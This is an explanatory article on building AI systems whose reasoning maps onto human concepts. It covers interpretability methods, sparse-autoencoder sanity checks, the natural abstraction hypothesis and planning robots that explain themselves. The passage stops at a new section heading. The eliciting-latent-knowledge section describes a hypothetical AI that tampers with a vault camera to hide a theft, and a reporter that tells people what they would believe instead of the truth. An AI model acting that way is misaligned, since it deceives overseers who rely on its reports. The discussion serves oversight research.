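# Building AI systems whose reasoning can be translated into human concepts

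## What does it mean for a machine to reason in human concepts?

An AI system is translatable by design when its developers build or train it so that the variables it computes with correspond to concepts people already have. This idea is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a system between its input and its output. Most interpretability researchers try to explain a finished system. Others try to make the system translatable as it is developed, through its training data, architecture or training objective.

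### How a network gets from input to output

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic steps arranged in layers. A network that grades knee X-rays for arthritis, for example, receives the image as a list of pixel brightnesses. The first layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. In symbols, the layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list coming in, W and b hold the weights, σ is the simple function, and h is the list going out. The next layer does the same to h, and the process repeats until the last list holds one score for each grade of arthritis. The network outputs the grade with the highest score. Researchers call the numbers in the lists between input and output activations, and the unit that produces one such number a neuron.

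A language model does similar arithmetic on text. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, explains that each layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, adds its result to that list. To choose the next token, the model scores every token y in its vocabulary by multiplying the final list h by a stored list W_y.

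The weights start out random. During training, developers run examples through the network, measure how far the outputs fall from the right answers, and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. This procedure does not specify what the activations, the network's internal numbers, should represent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that ordinary training rewards prediction, and so does not push a network to organise its activations into units that mean something to people. A network might grade knees equally well with one neuron that tracks bone spurs or with forty neurons, none of which tracks anything a radiologist would recognise.

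The second case is common in practice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported in 2024 that in Claude 3 Sonnet each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. One proposed reason is that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and cite work in which neurons responded to several unrelated things even though there were enough neurons to represent each one separately. For image classifiers, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) likewise notes that what the intermediate layers encode rarely matches features a person would pick out.

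In the same research, however, Anthropic isolated millions of recurring activation patterns, many of which matched recognisable things such as San Francisco, lithium and bugs in computer code. Those patterns were a small subset of what the model had learned, and finding the full set would have required more computation than training the model did. So a model's activations often represent human concepts, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will, or that anyone can find those concepts.

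### Concepts and mismatches

A concept is a unit of meaning that a person can recognise and name, such as "bone spur" or "sarcasm". Madsen and colleagues divide a concept into a variable that the network computes with and a description of that variable for people. Translation succeeds when the description is true of the variable. Some researchers use the term more broadly. Barez and colleagues count any reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a word for it. *FaCT* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, told its survey participants that images can share a clear concept even when the right word is hard to find.

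A conceptual model is the set of concepts, and relations between them, that a person or system uses to represent some part of the world. A radiologist's conceptual model of the knee includes cartilage, bone spurs and the gap between the bones, as well as the knowledge that worn cartilage narrows the gap.

Now suppose the network's best clue to arthritis is a faint texture in the bone that no radiologist has singled out. This is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the system's concepts do not correspond to those of the people it serves. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe machine concepts and human concepts as two sets that overlap but each contain plenty that the other lacks. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players,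 and whatever general pattern lay behind it still has no human name. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even the shared concepts don't match exactly, so that a network's "sentiment" is only roughly what people mean by the word.

Researchers disagree about how large the mismatch is. Hewitt and colleagues assume it exists and expect it to widen as machines outperform people. *Natural Latents* (2025), a mathematical paper on when two agents can translate each other's concepts, is more hopeful, citing the many human-interpretable structures in today's networks and signs that different networks converge on similar internal representations. Both views can be right, since a network may share most everyday concepts with people but use different ones in the areas where it performs best.

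People may still be able to learn a concept they lack. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates concepts that are "human-understood" from those that are "human-understandable" given the right explanation. The best evidence that the second group is larger comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at solving such positions. The result shows that people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from a machine, though four of the strongest players alive may be able to learn concepts that most people could not.

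A mismatch can also come from the labels. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats interpreting a network as translating between two vocabularies. In one of its examples, "Latin" concepts are paired with "English" concepts that mean the opposite, yet every calculation still comes out right. When several translations fit equally well, developers need another criterion to choose among them. They can set the translation before training or match variables to names afterward.

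### Explanations, and when they are faithful

Suppose the network grades a knee as severely arthritic, and the patient's doctor asks why. A post-hoc explanation is one that people produce after training, for a system that was not trained to be explainable. It might be a heat map laid over the X-ray, or a sentence such as "because of the bone spur on the inner edge". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a post-hoc method for language models. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training rewards the pair for close reconstructions. The texts are easy to read but sometimes false. Anthropic found some that mention phrases absent from the passage the model was processing.

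An explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts how changing the thing it cites would change the output. If the sentence about the bone spur is faithful, then taking the spur out of the calculation should lower the grade by about as much as the explanation implied. If the grade stays the same, the sentence was plausible but not faithful. Madsen and colleagues add that the altered input used in this test must be of a kind the network was trained on. Blacking out a patch of the X-ray, for example, might change the grade only because the network has never processed an image with a black patch.

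### The forms the goal takes

The most direct design makes the network compute its prediction from named concepts. The knee network would first compute one number for "bone spur" and another for "narrowed joint gap", then use those numbers to compute the grade. Researchers call the layer that holds these numbers a concept bottleneck. A doctor who sees that the number for the spur is wrong can correct it and have the network recompute the grade.

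Other researchers simplify the network's structure and leave the choice of concepts open. They might allow each neuron only a few connections, in the hope that each will have one recognisable function. People then have to inspect the network and name the concepts it uses. Barez and colleagues think named concepts suit cases where people already know which concepts are relevant. They prefer structural constraints for finding out what a network has learned, and therefore for safety work, where the worrying failures may be ones nobody thought to list.

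Language models can also reason in human language by writing out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought consists of words people know, but the answer need not depend on it because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, standard training does not tie the written steps to the computation that produces the answer. Designers who use this approach therefore have to make the answer depend on the text and keep the text legible.

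A system that plans needs a model of how the world behaves, and developers can require that model to be something people can read, such as a set of rules or a short program. In a model of the knee, for example, one rule might be that thin cartilage this year makes a narrower gap between the bones more likely next year. A doctor could dispute that rule without knowing anything about the network that produced it.

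Another approach is to model the listener, which lets the system keep whatever concepts it has. Developers add a model of what a particular person knows and believes, and the system uses it to explain what differs. A radiologist would need to hear about the unfamiliar bone texture and little else, whereas the patient may first need to know what a bone spur is. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works out part of the mathematics for a related purpose, helping people supervise very capable systems when they cannot see everything those systems do. It seeks a translation Ψ from the machine's features to the human's that satisfies Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o). Here o is what the person observes, ε(o) records which features the person believes are present, and ε̂(o) is the machine's version of that belief. If the person would overlook a feature, the machine's version must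 omit it too, or the translation will attribute to the person knowledge they do not have. The paper assumes that an exact translation exists for a sufficiently capable model, an assumption supported by earlier findings that networks often store human concepts in a simple linear form.

### Measuring what a design costs

Restricting a network to human concepts may make it less capable. A design's capability penalty is the performance it loses, or the extra computing power (compute) it needs, compared with an unconstrained system.

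Researchers usually measure a constraint's effect on a classifier in percentage points of accuracy. If the unconstrained network grades 90 of 100 X-rays correctly and the constrained one grades 87, accuracy falls by three points, but errors rise by 30 per cent, from 10 to 13.

Researchers usually measure a language model's capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are coarse measures, and Barez and colleagues list their familiar defects: test questions leak into training data, scores bunch up near the ceiling, and two models can earn the same score by different means, one of them a brittle shortcut. Equal scores near the top of a benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a constraint did not make a model less capable.

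Training loss, the error that training reduces, is a finer measure. For a language model that predicts one token at a time, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss that is 0.1 higher means the model gives the right token about 10% less probability on (geometric) average. Researchers can also convert the gap in loss into compute by working out how many times as much arithmetic the constrained model needs in training to match the unconstrained model's loss. Needing 1.2 times as much would be a nuisance, while needing 100 times as much would rule out the design for the largest models.

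Whichever measure researchers use, the measured effect of constraining a system to human concepts depends on the system they compare it with. A matched baseline is an unconstrained system with the same data, size and training compute. Without one, a gap in performance could come from a difference in any of these rather than from the constraint. For example, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model, around named concepts. It scores within roughly 10 per cent of the benchmark average for openly available models of similar size, but those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The shortfall combines the effects of the concepts and of less compute, and this comparison cannot separate them. The company therefore also trained families of models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of compute, to measure the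 layer's effect more directly.

None of these measures includes the human or machine labour of labelling. A network that predicts through named concepts generally needs training examples labelled with those concepts, and *OPTIMUS-Prime* gives this as its reason for avoiding the approach.

### What readable variables leave unexplained

A network can use readable variables and still contain steps that people can't read. The knee network may report a value for "bone spur" that a doctor can check against the image, but the layers that compute that value from pixels are as hard to interpret as those in any other network. Madsen and colleagues state this limit explicitly. They promise answers to specified questions about an output, but don't claim that people can understand the whole model. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer is near the end, just before the part that scores the next token, and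 holds about 4 per cent of the parameters.

Much of an ordinary model's processing can happen outside the readable part. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, which emerged in training without anyone designing them. They account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers delete them, multi-step reasoning collapses almost entirely, but fluent speech and simple recall survive. In one experiment, Claude processed a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it.

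## Why build this in, rather than explain a finished model?

Explaining a finished model lets developers train it in whatever way works best, which is a large advantage. Constraining a model's concepts during training makes sense only if explanations made afterwards are unreliable in a way that better tools won't soon fix, and if capable systems are unlikely to arrive at human concepts by themselves. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about both conditions for a decade. The evidence that explanations are unreliable is better than the evidence about which concepts capable systems will end up with.

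### Where the idea came from

Kaj Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) addressed the common worry that an AI might understand the world in a way too foreign for people to follow. He suggested that developers could directly train an AI to represent concepts in a similar way to humans. They would train a classifier to recognise concepts in recordings of human brain activity, then require the AI to organise its internal representation so that the same classifier recognised the right concepts there too. A sequel discussed what he called the problem of alien concepts.

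One commenter on the post instead proposed attaching a language network to the AI's internal state, training it to put the AI's thoughts into sentences, and logging the sentences to a text file. Sotala liked the idea but noted that the AI's concepts would keep changing, so the language network would need retraining, and nobody would know for certain what the new concepts corresponded to. Developers would therefore have no fully reliable set of correct translations to train on. Later work on the subject has largely been about this problem.

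*The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a catalogue of research topics that the non-profit Future of Life Institute prepared for a conference, has an entry headed "Implicit Human Concepts". It lists building AI that conceptualises the world in a similar way to humans as a possible aim. It suggests tying an AI's concepts to human-like primitives such as the senses, and keeping the relations that people see between concepts. It also raises the question of how learned versions of high-level human concepts would generalise, or fail to, in radically new contexts. For example, an AI's concept of theft might match ours in every familiar case but differ in an unfamiliar one.

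In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying problem as inaccessible information, meaning facts a model may use but people can't check directly. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates it with a world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Engineers train a network on the positions of the planets over a few hundred days, and it predicts later positions accurately. They can check each prediction against the sky, but they still don't have the laws of motion. If the network came with an account of how it made its predictions, they couldn't tell from the sky alone whether that account was true.

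### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, turned this into a precise problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that runs a vault built to protect a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts the footage that would follow. Another part searches for action sequences whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted footage alone.

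Some sequences will lead to a stolen diamond and a camera doctored so that the footage looks exactly as it would if the diamond were safe. But the predictor forecast that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft, so its calculation must include the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues use the term latent knowledge for information like this, which affects a model's predictions without appearing in its output.

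The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a further output stage that takes in the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train the reporter only on scenarios where people are sure of the answer, for instance those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant. They hope it will also answer truthfully when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

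Two very different reporters fit this training data equally well. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the footage, a the actions, and H(v, a) the answer a person would give after studying the footage and actions.

- The direct translator computes T(z), which converts the predictor's own variables into the human concept. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, T finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
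- The human simulator computes H(v, a). It works out what a person would believe and gives that as its answer.

People label the training examples, so every label is H(v, a). Because the people are right on these examples, T(z) = H(v, a) and neither reporter makes errors. The reporters' answers differ only when the footage fools people, and nobody can supply a correct label in those cases. If people had made occasional mistakes in the training set, the human simulator would score better, because it would reproduce them.

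Christiano and colleagues consider a series of repairs and find a counterexample to each. In one repair, developers have one person secretly operate the vault and label the results, since the operator knows about tampering that an observer would miss. This rules out a reporter that imitates the ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. That reporter would still miss an attack that exploited physics nobody understands.

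Another repair is to penalise complexity, though this could fail for a large enough predictor. The penalty ought to favour the direct translator, which needs only a set of conversions, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the conversions may grow longer as the predictor grows and its variables move further from human ones, while the human simulator stays the same size. The simulator could then be the simpler of the two.

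The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize competition for further ideas. One proposal was a regulariser (an extra term in the training objective that favours some solutions over others) that would reward reporters whose answers vary more. The idea was that a translator's answers would vary more than a human simulator's, because a translator distinguishes a diamond that is safe from one that only looks safe, while a human simulator answers "yes" in both cases. The center's *ELK prize results* also gives a counterexample to this proposal. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage, so its answers would vary without being true. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the center then tried to use whether a prediction arose in the usual way to distinguish cases where the predictor predicts that the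 diamond will stay from cases where it predicts only the appearance of a diamond.

These counterexamples show that an untruthful reporter can fit the data, but not that training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that direct translation is more natural for a network to learn. They deliberately study the worst case, discarding any strategy that fails in a single conceivable situation. In their main test case, both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net (a network of variables linked by probabilities). Even on the most sceptical reading, the counterexamples show that a reporter's score on questions people can check, however high, is no evidence of whether it is translating or simulating, and the questions people most need answered are the ones they can't check.

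It is less clear that building the concepts in would help. Suppose the predictor has to use a variable for "diamond present". If the same system must also predict what a camera in the street outside will show, a variable that tracked only appearances in the vault would make those predictions worse, so training pushes the variable towards the truth. Training does not push a separate reporter towards the truth in this way. But developers would still train the variable on labels from people, and it could drift towards "a person would think the diamond is present" if the predictor could carry the facts some other way.

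One strategy in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imitative generalisation, comes close to building translatability in. It searches for the change to people's conceptual model that would let them predict the world best. People adopt the improved model and use it to label the hard cases. The counterexample is an ontology mismatch, in which the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond", so people who adopted it could say nothing about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues also doubt that understanding takes as little computing power as prediction. A system that can explain why a protein folds in a particular way might need far more computing power to train than one that only predicts the fold. Their argument is therefore a reason to distrust translators trained after the model is finished, but it leaves open whether developers would have enough computing power to build translatability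 in.

### What probes and sparse autoencoders can establish

The vault is a thought experiment about future systems. In today's models, researchers most commonly look for a human concept with a probe, a small classifier trained on a finished model's activations. Given the activations h, a linear probe computes w·h + b and predicts that the concept is present if the result is above zero. For example, researchers might train a probe on the knee network from the previous section to predict whether the patient is over 60.

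If the probe is right 95 per cent of the time, the activations contain information about age, but the network may not use that information to grade the knee. Suppose the later layers respond to h only through u·h, where u is perpendicular to w. Moving h along w then changes the probe's prediction but not the grade. Explaining the grade as "high partly because the patient is old" would be unfaithful, however accurate the probe. Researchers have to intervene on a concept's internal pattern to find out whether the network uses it, as Anthropic did when it exchanged the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and checked which of Claude's answers changed.

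A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove that limit. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the space of activations, and for any x, nearly all the z values are zero. Researchers then describe each entry by looking at the passages that activate it. Anthropic used this method to find the millions of patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers hope that if an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately from so few entries, it must have found the concepts the model itself uses.

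Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that hope on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. When every direction was equally common, three of the four kinds reconstructed roughly two-thirds of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true directions; one matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows exactly the same number of active entries for every activation, recovered 99.9 per cent of the true directions.

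Real concepts are not equally common, so the researchers repeated the test with some directions far more frequent than others. All four kinds now reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others between 7 and 9 per cent, almost all of them from the most frequent. The method may therefore miss a concept that is rare and dangerous. Unlike real concepts, the artificial directions occurred independently of one another, but the researchers expect more realistic data to make recovery harder.

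Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones, mainly on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A "frozen decoder" autoencoder keeps its dictionary directions at their random starting values throughout training. A "frozen encoder" autoencoder keeps random weights in the part that decides which entries become active. In a "soft-frozen" autoencoder, the dictionary directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

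Soft-freezing made almost no difference to the usual scores. In one test, a language model read the description of an entry and guessed which passages would activate it. It was right 90 per cent of the time for an ordinary autoencoder and 88 per cent for a soft-frozen one, where chance is 50 per cent. Another test scores edits to a model's facts, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language as French. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen one 0.73.

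How damaging this is depends on how random a soft-frozen dictionary is. A direction at the limit of the constraint has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random starting direction and u is learned in training and can be any direction perpendicular to r. Training can therefore account for 36 per cent of the direction's squared length, so a soft-frozen autoencoder that performs well may have learned a good deal.

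The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. For one common design, they reconstructed 58 per cent of the variation with a frozen decoder and 60 per cent with a frozen encoder, against 85 per cent for ordinary training. On editing facts, they scored about 0.6, while ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74. The differences were small when the researchers probed for a concept, such as a text's sentiment or its programming language, using only the single best dictionary entry. In one comparison, ordinary training and a frozen decoder both reached 70 per cent accuracy, and a frozen encoder reached 65. With tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance.

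So the scores that researchers have used to show that a dictionary captures a model's concepts don't establish this, although some of them do distinguish learned directions from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the measurements rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and later tools may do better. But a concept built in from the start is easier to test in one respect, because its developers say in advance what the variable should mean and an experiment can prove them wrong, whereas researchers describe a dictionary entry only after seeing what activates it.

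### Would capable systems share our concepts anyway?

If capable systems learn to use human concepts on their own, developers who add a constraint to make them do so accept its drawbacks for no benefit. Explaining a finished model would also be much easier, since researchers would know what to look for.

The best-known argument for this view is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed. It holds that the world, more than the mind that studies it, determines which summaries are useful. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost all of its effects on its surroundings depend on its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities. Any system that has to predict those effects efficiently, whether a brain or a neural network, will end up with something like temperature.

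*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* builds on the hypothesis with an engineering argument. Many parts of an advanced AI, including its planner, would have to read from the same world model, so that model would need a consistent format. People who worked out the format could then read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time. The essay also reports evidence against a unified world model in current systems. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its text about the tower reflected the change, but its text about Rome didn't mention the tower. The essay suggests that current systems may have a unified world model that nobody has found, or may not yet be capable enough to need one. There is little evidence for either explanation so far.

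Wentworth and David Lorell stated part of the hypothesis mathematically in *Natural Latents* (2025). Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on how probable every combination of observations is, but each explains the observations with different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that a translation from his concepts to hers must exist.

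It must exist if Alice's latent A meets two conditions and Bob's latent B meets the first of them:

- **Mediation.** Once the latent is known, the two parts of the world tell you nothing more about each other: P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) · P(X₂ | A).
- **Redundancy.** Either part of the world is enough to work out the latent, so A = f(X₁) and also A = g(X₂).

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. When the conditions hold exactly, A is a function of B, and the proof is short. Because B mediates between X₁ and X₂, they are independent once B is fixed, and so are f(X₁) and g(X₂). But f(X₁) and g(X₂) both equal A, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing B also fixes A. Wentworth and Lorell show that a version of this result still holds when the conditions are met only approximately.

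Suppose a coin has an unknown bias θ, the probability of heads, and let X₁ be its first 1,000 flips and X₂ the next 1,000. Alice thinks in terms of θ. Once she knows θ, she learns nothing more about the second batch from the first, so θ mediates. She can also estimate θ from either batch alone, with a typical error of √(θ(1−θ)/1000), or about 0.014 when θ is 0.7, so redundancy holds approximately.

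Bob only counts the heads in the first batch and has no concept of bias. His count also mediates, because the order of the flips gives no further information about the second batch once the count is known. The theorem therefore implies that Alice's concept can be recovered from Bob's. If his count is 700, for example, the bias is 0.70, give or take 0.014.

The guarantee fails for other concepts. If Alice's latent were "the result of the 17th flip", neither the second batch nor Bob's count would reveal it. Even the coin's bias doesn't qualify if the batches are small. With ten flips in each, the typical error rises to about 0.14, so neither batch gives an accurate estimate of the bias.

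The theorem has three limitations when applied to advanced AI. It assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, but people will most want to use an AI where it predicts better than they do. It covers only concepts that show up in several parts of the world, which may be true of diamonds and temperatures but less true of consent. And it guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it or how complicated it is. In the vault example, the direct translator T(z) could exist and the developers could still end up with the human simulator.

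### Evidence from trained networks

Whether networks converge on human concepts is an empirical question, and some of the earliest evidence came from vision. In the discussion under *Concept Safety*, Sotala wrote that AI and human concepts would converge naturally only under two assumptions. The first was that the same way of organising concepts is best for both living cells and digital computers, and the second was that the human brain evolved something close to it. A commenter defended the first by pointing out that the first stage of the brain's visual cortex and the first layer of many image networks both learn to break an image into similar striped patterns, known as Gabor filters. Sotala thought the second assumption plausible for perception, where experiments show people combining sight and touch almost as well as probability theory allows. He expected the brain to organise abstract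 mathematics poorly, because mathematics is very recent in evolutionary terms, so an AI that did it well might organise it differently.

Chess is a stricter test than language of whether networks learn human concepts. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so we would expect it to pick up their concepts, but AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and saw no human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained probes for concepts that human players use, such as material balance and king safety. They could recover many of these concepts from the network's activations, and they saw them emerge during training. This is good evidence that some of our concepts reflect the game and not merely our habits. The probes show that the information is present, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose its moves.

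Other researchers compare networks with each other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks of all kinds are converging on one shared representation of reality. To test this, Huh and colleagues gave images to a vision network and their captions to a language model, then measured the overlap in which items each network represented as most alike. Better language models overlapped more with vision networks. The highest score was about 0.16, where 1 is complete overlap, and the paper leaves open whether a score that low reflects strong similarity with a lot of noise or weak similarity.

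Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) have since questioned part of the trend. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they found that larger networks can score higher on common measures of similarity simply because they are larger. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with what shuffled data would give, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but the similarity in which items are close neighbours remained. So different networks do seem to represent the same things as similar, but that is a weaker claim than a shared representation of reality. The finding also compares networks only with each other, and two networks could share a concept that no person has.

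Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that were, in most respects, no better than people at their tasks. *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety*, written by Evan Hubinger in 2019, reports a conjecture by Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research and co-founder of Anthropic, that the pattern changes once models surpass people. In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat more capable ones are harder because they have only muddled versions of the right concepts. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and easier to recognise, but past that level they become increasingly alien. Christiano and colleagues thought something similar was possible for language models, in which case it would become unclear whether a model was explaining its own beliefs or only predicting what a human would say.

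If Olah is right, finding recognisable concepts in today's models does not guarantee that more capable models will have them, and an unconstrained system would be hardest to translate where people most needed the translation. Restricting a system to human concepts would also reduce its performance most there, because its extra ability would come from the alien concepts. There is little direct evidence about systems that exceed human ability. The nearest thing to a test is AlphaZero, which plays chess far better than any person, and the results are mixed. McGrath and colleagues found familiar chess concepts in it, and Schut and colleagues found others that they had to teach to grandmasters.

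## How can a system explain itself to someone who does not share its model?

The most exact of the designs that model the listener comes from research on robots that plan with explicit facts and rules. It is harder to extend to neural networks, especially when the listener has no concept for what the network has learned.

### Correcting the listener's model

A planning program works from a model that lists the starting conditions, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. It searches for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. In much of the earlier work, planners explained their plans using only this model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called that a soliloquy because it ignores what the listener believes. They proposed model reconciliation, in which the system corrects the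 listener's model until the plan makes sense in it.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot uses its own model, M_R, to find the lowest-cost plan, π*. It also has an estimate of the person's model, M_H. An explanation is a set of changes to M_H, each of which makes it agree with M_R on one more point. The explanation is complete when the changed model, M′, satisfies C(π*, M′) = C*(M′). A person who planned with M′ would then find no plan with a lower cost than the robot's.

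Suppose a rescue robot has to reach someone trapped in a damaged building, and its commander outside has a map from before the disaster. On that map, the main corridor takes 4 minutes and a detour through the loading bay takes 9. The robot takes the detour. Its own map differs from the commander's in four ways:

- Rubble blocks the main corridor.
- The wall between the lobby and the garage has collapsed. If the garage were clear, a route through it would take 5 minutes.
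- Rubble blocks the far end of the garage.
- Rubble blocks a staircase on another floor.

An explanation can include or leave out each of the four differences, so there are 16 candidates, counting the empty one. Six make the detour the best route on the commander's corrected map. All six include the rubble blocking the main corridor, and any that include the collapsed wall also include the rubble in the garage. The shortest includes only the blocked corridor. Chakraborti and colleagues call the shortest complete explanation minimally complete.

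Such a short explanation can stop working if the commander later hears about the collapsed wall, because the garage will then look like a 5-minute route and the detour will seem foolish again. A minimally monotonic explanation is the shortest one that stays complete whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about. Here it needs two statements, that rubble blocks the corridor and that rubble blocks the garage, and it can leave out the staircase.

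The two models can also differ on what an action requires. Fetch, a mobile robot, has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. The tucking looks like a wasted step to someone who doesn't know this. The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

Finding the shortest explanation can take a lot of computing because each additional difference between the models doubles the number of candidates, which reaches 1,024 with ten differences. In one block-stacking puzzle, Chakraborti and colleagues' search for the shortest complete explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and almost two hours when they differed in ten. In two kinds of puzzle, the listener needed only one to three corrections to reconcile models with ten differences, but in a third kind, about deliveries, the listener needed four or five corrections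 for models with five differences.

### Doing what the listener expects

A robot can avoid having to explain itself by choosing a plan that the person already expects, which researchers call an explicable plan. In the notation above, the robot looks for a plan π that reaches the goal in reality and whose cost in the person's model, C(π, M_H), is close to the lowest possible in that model, C*(M_H). The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores explicability based on the distance between the robot's plan and the set of plans the person expects.

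The commander expects the robot to use the main corridor, but it can't unless it can clear the rubble. So an explicable plan may be inefficient or may not exist. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up with the same main title, measured plan costs in a mock search-and-rescue task. The best plans on the robot's map had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 map corrections to explain. The best plans on the person's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, almost three times as high. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. These ratios depend on the maps the researchers drew, but they show that matching people's expectations can require a far less efficient plan than correcting them.

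Explicable plans didn't remove the need for explanations. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was the best one on their own map. This may be because the game rewarded caution and the best route through a maze of rubble is hard to find. The theory assumes that the listener can plan as well as the robot and lacks only a correct model. Someone who can't easily compare the routes may also need to see the comparison.

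### Testing map corrections on people

The same follow-up tested whether people find corrections to a map a natural and useful kind of explanation. In one experiment, participants played the robot and marked up a teammate's outdated map to justify 12 plans. Twelve people were asked only to show that each plan worked and was the best, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 were asked to do the same with as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Many participants also added notes in their own words, and some compared the costs of particular routes. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

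In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. Each saw the robot's route and a map that they knew might be out of date, and had to judge whether the route was the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. The great majority of those who asked for explanations reached the right answer, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

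This is good evidence that people can use such corrections, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had given the participants their maps, so the robot's estimate of what they believed was exact. Most participants also said they trusted the robot more. Since every plan in the game would have worked, their answers don't show whether they would have noticed a bad one.

The shortest explanation also isn't always the one people prefer. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that a plan can have several equally short explanations, and cites an experiment in which people valued some of them more than others. One remedy is to let the listener choose the topic. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person asks why the system did not do something else, and the system adds that alternative to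 the problem as a requirement and plans again. If the commander asked for a route through the main corridor, the robot would answer that no such route exists. The robot can tell from the question what the commander had in mind, so it has to guess less.

### Using the listener's concepts when the system has no symbols

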